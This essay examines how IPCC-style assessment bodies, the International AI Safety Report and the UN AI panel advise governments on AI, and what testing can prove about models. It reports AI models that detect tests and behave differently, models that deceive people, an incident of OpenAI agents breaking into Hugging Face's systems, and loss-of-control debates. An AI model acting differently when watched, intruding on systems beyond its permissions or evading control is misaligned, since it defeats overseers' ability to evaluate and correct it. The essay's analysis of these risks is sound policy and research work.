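# Can scientific assessment bodies give governments useful advice on AI?

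## What is a scientific assessment, and what would make one useful?

A scientific assessment body is a standing group of experts that governments task with judging what existing research shows on a policy question. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded in 1988 and which now has 195 member governments. Its design later influenced the panel on biodiversity. People want similar bodies in other fields, including chemicals and digital technology, according to Hughes (2025), *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a study for a planned body on antimicrobial resistance. AI already has an *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at a summit in 2023, and a United Nations panel whose design draws on the IPCC's.

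A scientific assessment body such as the IPCC works from studies that other scientists have already done and runs no experiments of its own. The IPCC's reports carry weight with governments because hundreds of experts write them and every member state approves them, according to the Reuters article *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026).

Literature reviews and scientific assessments both draw on existing studies. A review's author chooses the question and is accountable to a journal editor, whereas governments set the question for an assessment and the assessors must state how sure they are of each answer. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) lists three things policy needs from scientists: generating evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus on it. A review stops at synthesis, while the IPCC also attempts consensus.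 Bommasani thought nobody was yet forming a consensus on the evidence about AI, but he was writing before the UN panel existed.

Regulators make binding decisions. They weigh cost, law and public tolerance along with the science, and they often have to decide before researchers have settled the matter. The IPCC, by contrast, calls its summaries "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". Its authors may report what a given path of emissions would do to sea level, but they leave governments to decide whether to take that path.

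Lobbyists start from the conclusion a client wants, and it took the IPCC some effort to keep them apart from its assessments. In its first two cycles, industry and environmental groups could intervene while governments approved the text. Hughes recounts that the IPCC curtailed this in 1995, at a session where observers saw the Global Climate Coalition, a US industry group, dealing with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that appeared to slow the meeting. Governments with a stake in the answer still have a say in the wording.

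### One cycle of the IPCC

The IPCC publishes a full assessment every five to seven years. Three working groups each write a volume (on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to cut emissions), and a synthesis follows. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* outlines the sequence, and the procedures the IPCC (2013) adopted describe it in detail.

Work begins with scoping. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau (experts whom the governments elect to lead the cycle) nominate people for a meeting that drafts an outline. The governments, sitting as the Panel, then decide whether to have a report and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. For the current cycle, the seventh, scientists held the scoping meeting in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024, and delegates took up the draft outlines in Hangzhou two months later, as described in Business Standard's *IPCC gathers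 in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report*. The outline matters to governments because authors will struggle to assess a question that has no chapter. Governments can also fail to agree at this stage. In December 2026, more than three years into the cycle, they had still not fixed publication dates for the three volumes, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026).

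The Bureau members of each working group then choose the authors from candidates nominated by the same three parties, with some freedom to add others. They must aim for a range of scientific views, a spread of regions, gender balance, and a mix of new and returning authors. Hughes found that most scientists put themselves forward through a national contact point, and that some governments make their own selection before passing the names on. Two scientists lead each chapter, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Authors receive no pay for their time.

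The authors then write a first draft. They give priority to peer-reviewed work but may use government and industry reports if they vouch for the quality. Where experts disagree and each side has significant support, the authors must describe the competing views. Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on this draft. The authors then revise it, draft the summary for policymakers, and send both to experts and governments, who have at least eight weeks to comment. Two or more review editors per chapter check that the authors have dealt with every comment. The IPCC publishes the comments and replies once the report is out.

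The last step, which has no counterpart in ordinary science, is a session where delegates discuss and agree the summary for policymakers line by line with the authors in the room. The summary is a short version of the assessment for governments. For the 2021 physical-science volume, the session ran from 26 July to 6 August, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021). Governments only "accept" the underlying chapters, which means that they regard them as comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not gone through them line by line.

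Some of the changes are small and pointed. In the draft that governments received in 2021, the introduction to the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* listed "limiting climate change" among its subjects. The approved text (Allan, Arias and colleagues, *Summary for Policymakers*, 2021) changed this to "limiting human-induced climate change". Changes to the summary also lead to changes in the longer report. A list of edits to the technical summary in the IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* (2021), dated three days after the approval, replaced a loose sentence about how well climate models reproduce past warming. The more precise replacement said that the average of the new models stays within 0.2°C of the observations over most of the historical period. The IPCC's rules let authors make substantive changes at that stage only to keep the long text consistent with the approved summary.

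The text became more exact in that case, but the procedure can also make it less exact, because the IPCC decides by consensus and a session has to accommodate every strongly held objection. Hughes notes that governments have had passages reworded and removed. She also describes the procedure as useful, because officials who review and comment on a report learn the science and come to regard the result as partly their own.

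### Calibrated language

The IPCC uses calibrated language, a set of fixed terms for uncertainty that are each tied to a stated range of probability or level of confidence. This gives "likely" the same meaning whichever team of authors uses it, so governments can compare one finding with another. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out two scales, one for confidence and one for likelihood, and the IPCC's 2021 report still used them. Authors use the likelihood scale when they can put a probability on an outcome.

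| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% |
| Very likely | at least 90% |
| Likely | at least 66% |
| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

Allan and colleagues wrote that "Human influence has likely increased the chance of compound extreme events since the 1950s". (A heatwave and a drought at the same time would be a compound event.) "Likely" here means they put the probability of this at about two in three or higher. The range extends up to certainty, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". "About as likely as not" is for cases where authors have grounds for a probability near one half. Mastrandrea and colleagues rule out using it to mean that nobody knows.

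The confidence scale has five steps, from very low to very high, and no percentages. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence is highest when the evidence is robust and agreement is high, and it falls as either weakens, although the authors have some discretion over the exact step. For example, one finding in the 2021 summary reads "Marine heatwaves have approximately doubled in frequency since the 1980s (high confidence)". The label rates the evidence and agreement behind the claim, so reading it as a 90 per cent probability is a mistake.

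Some findings belong on neither scale. Where the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state a finding as fact, as Allan and colleagues did when they called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Where the evidence is weak, they report only the two ratings. For example, Allan and colleagues found "limited evidence, with medium agreement" that human influence has contributed to ice loss in Antarctica. Mastrandrea and colleagues prescribe reporting only the ratings for quantities whose causes scientists understand poorly or cannot measure, and many questions about AI fit that description.

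Using a fixed set of likelihood words does not guarantee good judgment. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. There is also evidence that readers interpret the same likelihood word differently depending on how bad the outcome would be.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

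A report can be careful about uncertainty and still go unread. Cash, Clark and colleagues argued in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that efforts to use science in decisions are more likely to succeed when the information is credible, salient and legitimate at the same time. They had defined these terms in a 2002 working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*. Information is credible if its users find it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is salient if it bears on a choice they face and reaches them while they are facing it. It is legitimate if they think the process that produced it was fair and considered their interests. All three are judgments by particular audiences, so one government may find a report credible while its neighbour does not.

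In their working paper, Cash and colleagues use the Global Biodiversity Assessment as their example of failed salience. Its main intended readers, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored its answers. To illustrate legitimacy, they point to the early IPCC, where participants from developing countries began to object that the process included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective.

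The IPCC also lost credibility over a claim in its 2007 volume on impacts that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. No sound study supported the date, and in January 2010 the IPCC conceded that it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence. The claim was one passage in a very long volume, but amid wider criticism that year, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, to review the IPCC's whole process. The guidance on uncertainty described above incorporates some of the council's recommendations.

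Raising one of the three qualities can lower another. Involving officials makes the experts more likely to answer the right questions, which increases salience, but it can reduce credibility because outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the answers. Bodies that use line-by-line approval are in effect judging that salience and legitimacy are worth some risk to credibility.

Cash and colleagues built this scheme from case studies of water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries. They claim that advice will probably have no effect if it falls below some threshold on any one quality, but they do not claim to know where the thresholds lie, so the scheme is more useful for explaining a failure afterwards than for predicting one. It is also mainly about whether people will take up a report, and people sometimes take up reports that are wrong.

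A blunter test is therefore also useful: would a reasonable government, meaning one that has not already made up its mind, decide better with the report than without it? Without the report, ministers would still have their own staff, company briefings and the newspapers. An impeccable report fails the test if it repeats what they already knew, while preventing a bad law is enough for a rough report to pass. The test applies to climate, ozone, nuclear and AI panels, and the difficulty in each case is finding out what officials would have done without the report.

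### Why AI is hard to assess

Engineers design an aircraft part by part, so an assessor can ask what each part is for and how often it fails. Developers of a modern AI model instead choose a general structure, a body of data and a measure of success, then run a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. Nobody picked any of those numbers for a purpose, and no design drawing shows how the model arrives at an answer. People have learned most of what they know about a model by watching what it does.

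AI models also change within months. The physics of the climate, though complicated, does not change while assessors write. Allan and colleagues considered papers that journals had accepted by 31 January 2021, and governments approved the summary on 6 August. That delay did little harm to findings about the climate, but in six months an AI developer may well replace the model that the papers were about. More research does not by itself solve this problem. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received over 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet Bommasani points out that there is still very little evidence on something as basic as what people use the main models for.

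David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general form of this difficulty, which he called the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology cheaply when it is new, but they cannot yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms, workers and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. When a city discovers that cars pollute its air, for example, it already has suburbs that people can reach only by car.

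The *International AI Safety Report* brought the term "evidence dilemma" into the discussion of AI. Governments that act before the evidence is in risk making bad rules, while those that wait for it risk acting too late. This overlaps with Collingridge's dilemma, but he was concerned with how the power to change a technology shrinks as society comes to depend on it. The evidence dilemma concerns how much proof a government should want before acting, and it would remain even if the technology never became entrenched. A government that could easily withdraw a model from use would still have to decide whether a warning about the model justified doing so, and serious harm might come before any proof.

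Collingridge also assumed that knowledge would come, though late. With AI it may not, because a model can go out of use before anyone has finished studying it. To counter entrenchment, Collingridge recommended choices that people can correct later, whereas the evidence dilemma calls for better evidence sooner or, failing that, a frank account of how weak the current evidence is. An assessment body can give that account whatever the state of the research.

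## How do the AI assessment bodies work, and who can influence them?

Two bodies produce international assessments of AI for governments. The International AI Safety Report began as a single British government commission and is now a series. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) is a standing group of 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Neither body has governments approve a summary line by line, as the IPCC does. People who want to shape the findings therefore have to do it in other ways, for instance through the choice of experts, the deadline, the funding for staff or the supply of evidence.

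### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where representatives of 28 countries and the European Union backed a plan for a report on the state of the science, with Bengio as chair. His team published an interim version in May 2024, just before a follow-up summit in Seoul, and the first full report in January 2025, just before one in Paris. In October and November 2025 the team added two short "key updates". It had concluded that AI was moving too fast for one report a year, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the chair. The second full edition, 220 pages long, came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. No third edition had appeared by early October.

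Governments nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which for the second edition had members from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN. The panel advises on the report and comments on drafts, but researchers working under Bengio write it. Outside reviewers, some of them from AI companies, also comment. In all, over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Bengio has final responsibility for the text, so he can decide without a vote when a government's nominee and a chapter's writers disagree.

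The British government has more influence over this arrangement than any other government. It commissioned the report, and the secretariat sits in its AI Security Institute, a state body that tests AI models, according to the launch release (PR Newswire, 2026). The secretariat provides operational support, and nothing suggests that it has dictated findings. Still, the government could end the series if it stopped paying for the staff.

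*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) gives the main findings of the 2026 edition. Leading systems reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025 but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. At least 700 million people used such systems every week, though estimated adoption stayed below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Criminals were using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision) finished in the top 5 per cent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition. Some models could tell a test from real use and behave differently.

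Several companies released models in 2025 with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. The tests did not show that the models would provide such help.

Bengio's team makes no policy recommendations, but Bengio himself does when he speaks as a researcher. In the interview with Transformer, he argued that an international agreement on AI would be in the rational interest of various countries. Many IPCC authors also hold strong views on climate policy, but no single author has the final say over the IPCC's text.

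### The UN panel

A UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel, and member states then promised one in the Global Digital Compact, their 2024 agreement on digital technology. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments to which the panel reports.

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the 40 seats. Three UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *New AI panel to give insights on opportunities, risks and impacts* (2026). The Secretary-General then recommended a list. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and on 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay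 against. The United States objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Two members are American and two are Chinese. All members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

The resolution limits the panel to the non-military domain, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons or the use of AI by armed forces to make chemical or biological weapons. The panel may assess whether AI helps a criminal group break into a power station, but not whether it helps an army do the same. Since much of the software is the same in both cases, governments that rely on the panel will get an incomplete picture of the risk.

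The panel had very little time. The United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* records that Secretary-General António Guterres told the members at their first meeting, in March 2026, that they had a few months to settle their working methods, form working groups and deliver an assessment. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The panel's account of the process mentions no outside review before publication and describes consultation with external experts as a later step. The IPCC's two rounds of review alone normally take about sixteen weeks, nearly as long as the panel had for the whole job. The next annual report, the first to follow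 a full year of work, is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. In the meantime the panel has issued one thematic brief, in September 2026, on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The preliminary report covers much more ground than Bengio's other series. It has chapters on health, farming, jobs, human rights, culture and children as well as on security. Its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. Much of the rest concerns who has AI and who lacks it:

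- The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent.
- Private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025.
- 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.
- Governments and companies have devised over 40 types of governance instrument but rarely measure whether they work.

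The panel sometimes draws conclusions too quickly. For example, it compares a roughly 15 per cent relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations with Danish data that show almost no effect, and infers that the same technology produces different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the difference could also come from who was studied, because the Danish figure is not for the same age group.

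| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, 2025 |
| Role of governments in choosing experts | Nominate the advisory panel, which does not write | Appoint all 40 members, on the Secretary-General's recommendation |
| Scope | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
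| Responsibility for the text | The chair | The 40 members together |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute | UN digital office, with staff from other UN agencies |
| Government approval of the text | None | None |

### How the two bodies state agreement

The UN panel describes its report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point contained in this document". This rule probably made it possible for 40 people from many disciplines and political systems to publish a report within three months. But it also means that readers can't tell whether all 40 support a given sentence or a dozen of them dislike it.

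Bengio's team has less need for a consensus rule because one person is responsible for the text. Contributors advise and draft without endorsing every line. Where experts disagree, the team usually reports in general terms that some researchers think one thing and others think another.

The UN panel and Bengio's team both express uncertainty in ordinary prose, without the calibrated language the IPCC uses. In the UN panel's report, "likely", "may" and "could" have their everyday meanings and aren't tied to defined probabilities. The panel writes, for example, that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which a reader could take to mean one chance in a thousand or one in three. The panel distinguishes levels of confidence only roughly, in a section near the end that lists subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific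 conclusions". These include whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy, and how far AI raises the risk of an intentionally created pandemic.

Loss of control, the possibility that people will be unable to direct or stop an AI system, is among the most contested subjects in the field, and the two bodies treat it differently. The first full International AI Safety Report, written by Bengio's team, described scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. It reported broad agreement that AI systems at the time could not cause this, but wide disagreement about whether it would happen in the next several years. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition still held that current systems lacked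 the necessary capabilities, but found that they were improving in relevant areas. A minister who reads this learns what experts agree and disagree on, but not how many hold each view or who they are.

The UN panel's report contains no such passage. Its executive summary states that "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking", and a later chapter states that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as agents gain more freedom to act. The panel does not define loss of control, estimate its probability or mention any disagreement about it. This silence is not just a matter of style, because the panel does record disagreement on other subjects. It describes economic forecasts that differ by a factor of ten, and it notes that some experts contest whether AI interfered with recent elections. Every member may have accepted the limited claim that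 reliable methods are lacking, or some may have objected and the drafters left their objections out, but an outsider has no way to find out.

These statements are thinly sourced. The chapter's paragraph on loss of control cites nothing. A similar sentence in the chapter on governance cites a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small research group in California, and a paper that old cannot show what methods exist in 2026. The claim may well be right, and the panel cites more recent work on models that deceive people and recognise when they are being tested. But under the IPCC's system, the panel would have had to rate the evidence and the agreement separately, which would have forced it to discuss both.

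The panel did define loss of control when it returned to the subject in September. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), control is lost when people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. This definition is much broader than the one Bengio's team used. An agent that staff can shut down only on some attempts would meet the panel's definition, even though the staff would still have a way to regain control. One government could therefore read that loss of control is beyond current systems while another reads that it is close, even if the panel and Bengio's team agree on every fact. According to the panel's page for the September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the members did not estimate the probability or timing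 of a severe case.

The co-chairs also make public statements of their own, which reach more people than the chapters do. At the July launch, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The closest statement in the executive summary is that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. It is much easier to demonstrate that an agent can disobey instructions than to show how AI could cause a catastrophe.

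The two bodies are not independent sources. They have the same chair, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report as evidence at least six times, including for its account of how AI systems can diverge from human goals.

### Should governments approve the text?

A week after the preliminary report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned whether the panel was as independent as its name suggests. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained whether states could filter the panel's findings, as they can at the IPCC, or whether the panel set its own agenda. The panel answered part of this in a September press release, saying that its findings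 "are not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work.

Governments can still influence the panel in other ways. They appoint its members, and the date of the Global Dialogue sets its deadline. The panel has also said it is ready to take on new tasks that member states set. Germany, Japan and Spain help fund it, as does a private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund. These forms of influence are less precise than the power to strike out a sentence, and a government can do little with them once a draft exists.

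The case for line-by-line approval is that it gives officials a sense of ownership, and ministries find it hard to disown a report that their officials helped to word. A government that had no part in a report can easily ignore it, and the governments that matter most for AI are few. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models, and the United States voted against the panel's membership. If the US government will not read the panel's work, approval from a hundred other governments will have little effect on how American companies build AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the problem as a fragile balance. Scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, but governments need assessments that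 take account of political realities, and institutions that lose this balance decline.

Requiring governments to approve each line would do more harm to reports on AI than it does to reports on climate. The preliminary report gives the American and Chinese shares of the world's AI computing power and discusses an American company's model, Anthropic's Mythos, by name as a cybersecurity danger. Delegations would fight over sentences like these, and the IPCC's experience suggests that some would become vaguer. Approval would also delay publication. The panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in about ten weeks after the event, and it could hardly have done so if the United States, where OpenAI is based, had been entitled to object to each line.

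AI assessment bodies could take a middle course by following the IPCC's earlier stages, where governments comment on a draft and the authors decide what to change. Officials would get some of the familiarity that approval brings, and anyone could later read which government had asked for a finding to be softened. The International AI Safety Report comes close to this, since government nominees comment and the chair decides. For bodies that must publish within months, comment without a veto seems better than government approval. It does not solve the problem of a powerful government that declines to take part, but neither would approval, because a government that took part could block findings.

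### Members from companies, and evidence from companies

The preliminary report lists the panel's members by country but doesn't name their employers. Several came from the industry they assess. Joëlle Barral came from Google DeepMind, Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business. Each member has promised not to accept instructions from any government "or other source", which includes employers. But employees can usually tell which findings would be bad for their company without instructions, and the promise doesn't cover salaries or shares.

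In their July article, Tucker and colleagues argued that promises from the panel were not enough. The panel had named its donors without giving amounts or conditions, or distinguishing money from in-kind help, and its report contained no declarations of members' interests. They said none of this was evidence of capture, but that outsiders had no way to check.

There is a reasonable case for including people from companies. Private firms build nearly all the leading models, so a panel without anyone who has worked on one would have to guess how developers train and test them. Three or four such members among 40 cannot decide a finding on their own. Academics have interests too, including research funds, start-ups and reputations that depend on a particular view of AI. Bengio, for example, is scientific director of LawZero, an organisation he founded to develop safer AI, which stands to gain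 if governments take the risks seriously. These points support publishing all members' interests, and having members stand aside from passages about their own employers, more than banning people from companies.

Companies have more influence over the evidence, because they control much of the test data on their own models. Tucker and colleagues noted that the UN panel criticises developers for assessing themselves and then relies on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. Parts of the panel's report support this criticism. Its discussion of Mythos draws on Anthropic's own announcement and on an article by engineers at Mozilla, who had used the model to find flaws in their Firefox browser. Mozilla did not build Mythos, so its account provides some check on Anthropic's. A panel made up entirely of professors would have had to use the same sources.

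Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) returned to the subject in October with a different complaint, arguing in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in treats a company's poor oversight as a technical puzzle about the model's goals. If so, the brief helps OpenAI, whether or not anyone lobbied for it. They overstate the case somewhat, since the panel's press release identifies neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* also quotes the brief on failures of network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. But the panel calls the agents' goals the more serious concern, and a government that agrees may consider research on models before the company's liability.

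The UN has interests as well. The three UN bodies that reviewed the candidates also provide staff for the secretariat, and nine rapporteurs from UN agencies and departments supported the work on the preliminary report. In it, the panel describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for talks between governments and AI developers, and suggests that a fund proposed by the Secretary-General "may help" poorer countries. These remarks favour the panel's host, and they are unusual for a body that is not allowed to prescribe policy. But the members may have reached both views on their own, and the drafting staff answer to them on substance.

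### Would an "IPCC for AI" settle questions too early?

Some critics object to any AI panel that seeks scientific consensus. When governments founded the IPCC, physicists had understood for about a century why carbon dioxide warms the air, but AI researchers have no comparable account of why a large model behaves as it does. The critics argue that a panel will therefore give official standing to whatever most of its members happen to believe that year. They expect funders and regulators to then adopt the panel's vocabulary, and researchers with different views to find it harder to get funding or a hearing. Governments used to discussing "loss of control" may also classify new incidents that way when "negligence" would fit as well.

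Defenders of the panel can reply that its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. They can also say that its members will revise their findings every year, whereas an IPCC finding stands for five years or more, and that a panel may agree on how little anyone knows, which helps a government whose other advisers sound certain.

These replies are good if the panel follows its mandate, but it did not do so on loss of control in its first report. Tucker and colleagues reasonably complained that the members had played down the differences one would expect among forty experts from many disciplines. Yearly revision helps only if the panel points out what it has changed and why, since otherwise last year's mistake disappears from the new edition without explanation. The remedy can be short, as in January 2025, when Bengio's other team explained in a few sentences that experts disagreed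 about loss of control and what the main positions were.

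## What can be learned about an AI system whose inner workings cannot be read?

Researchers cannot yet explain why a large model behaves as it does, as critics of AI panels rightly say, but doctors have often used treatments without knowing how they work. Surgeons took up ether as an anaesthetic in 1846, and scientists still argue about how general anaesthetics remove consciousness. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane, a British pharmacologist, did not show until 1971 that it works by blocking the body's production of prostaglandins. Until then, doctors gave sensible advice on doses and side effects by observing people who took it. A panel can therefore advise a government without knowing the mechanism, provided the conditions that made the doctors' method work also hold for AI.

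### Why doctors could manage without a mechanism

An aspirin tablet from 1960 contained the same molecule as one from 1910, so what doctors learned in one decade still held in the next. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models every few months, and even a fixed model behaves differently when a company gives it new instructions or connects it to new tools. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are more stable because the original file does not change. But users can retrain them and weaken or remove their safeguards, as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out. Assessors can partly address this by naming the exact version and set-up behind each finding, though the finding will still go out of date as quickly as the model.

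Doctors had also watched the drug in people much like their next patient. Nobody ran a randomised trial of aspirin in 1899, but its use by millions of people eventually served a similar purpose. Even so, doctors established only in the early 1980s that aspirin raises the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness, in children with flu or chickenpox. AI tests cover a much smaller share of what users will do. People ask the same model for recipes, legal advice and computer code, and some, unlike aspirin's users, deliberately look for requests that make it misbehave.

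Finally, an AI system may work out that it is being tested, a problem pharmacologists never had to solve because a drug cannot detect a trial. They did have to deal with patients' expectations. Patients may feel better simply because they think they have had the real treatment, so researchers give some of them a dummy pill and tell nobody who got which. This is called blinding.

Some uses of AI come close to meeting all three conditions. A tax office that wants a model to sort its incoming post can freeze the version, test it on a random sample of real letters and check the results by hand. The model would probably sort letters the same way in the test as in normal use. A panel could give good advice about that model without knowing how it works. Giving good advice is much harder for a general-purpose model that anyone can use and that its developer will replace within months.

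### What a clean test can prove

Suppose an assessor runs a model 3,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.001, so the assessor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails no more than about once in 1,000 runs. In general, n runs without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 3/n at the same confidence level.

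A failure rate of at most one in 1,000 still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the UN panel. If each of them made a single request, even a failure rate of one in a million would mean about 1,000 failures a week. To show that the rate was that low, an assessor would need about three million test runs without a failure. That many failures a week would be serious if they gave people usable help with a weapon, though not if they were poor restaurant tips.

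The bound also assumes that the test runs resemble real use and that the assessor notices every failure. If the assessor, or the software that marks the answers, catches half of the failures, 3,000 clean runs support a bound of only one in 500.

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Civil airliners, for example, are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that testing alone cannot establish that software is this reliable. For an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To give it an even chance of running for a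 billion more hours, the observer would need to have already seen a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. Running many copies at once would reduce the calendar time needed, but not the total hours of operation.

A program needs less testing if the observer already has good reason to trust it, but Littlewood and Strigini found that such reasons are usually weak. One such reason is the developer's record. If all n products made by a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the expected probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company that has released ten models without a disaster, this is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance of failure. The formula also assumes that the eleventh model resembles the first ten, although developers usually advertise new models as different from the old ones.

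Repairing each fault as it appears helps less and less over time, because the faults that cause frequent errors tend to be found and fixed first. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so an assessor cannot simply add the failure-free hours from before the repair to those after it. Retraining an AI model to remove one bad behaviour can likewise change others, so the same caution applies.

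Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stressed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had never proposed one numerical limit for all systems. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but they argued that as the number of runs grows, the main doubt becomes whether the test set-up and the method of marking can be trusted. Assessors of AI face the same problem, because nobody can read three million answers and they often have to let another model do the marking.

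Testing cannot establish that a model will almost never do something catastrophic, but it can support more modest claims. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. A panel could likewise establish by testing that a model makes fewer mistakes than clerks do when transcribing medical notes.

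### When the model can recognise a test

Clean test runs are much weaker evidence if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The assessor should not count the runs in which the model recognises the test, because they show nothing about how it behaves at other times. The table starts from the same 3,000 clean runs and assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Runs that still count | Upper bound on the failure rate in real use | Possible failures in a million uses |
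|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half | 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 30 | about 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
| All | 0 | no bound | 1,000,000 |

More testing does not help in the last row, and an assessor cannot tell from 3,000 clean results which row applies.

Researchers who run drug trials sometimes check their blinding by asking patients to guess which treatment they received. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on 12 AI models. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. Some questions were direct and others indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so 0.5 is guesswork and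 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, which means that AI tests are already poorly blinded. The blinding also seems to be getting worse, because the newest model did best within each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

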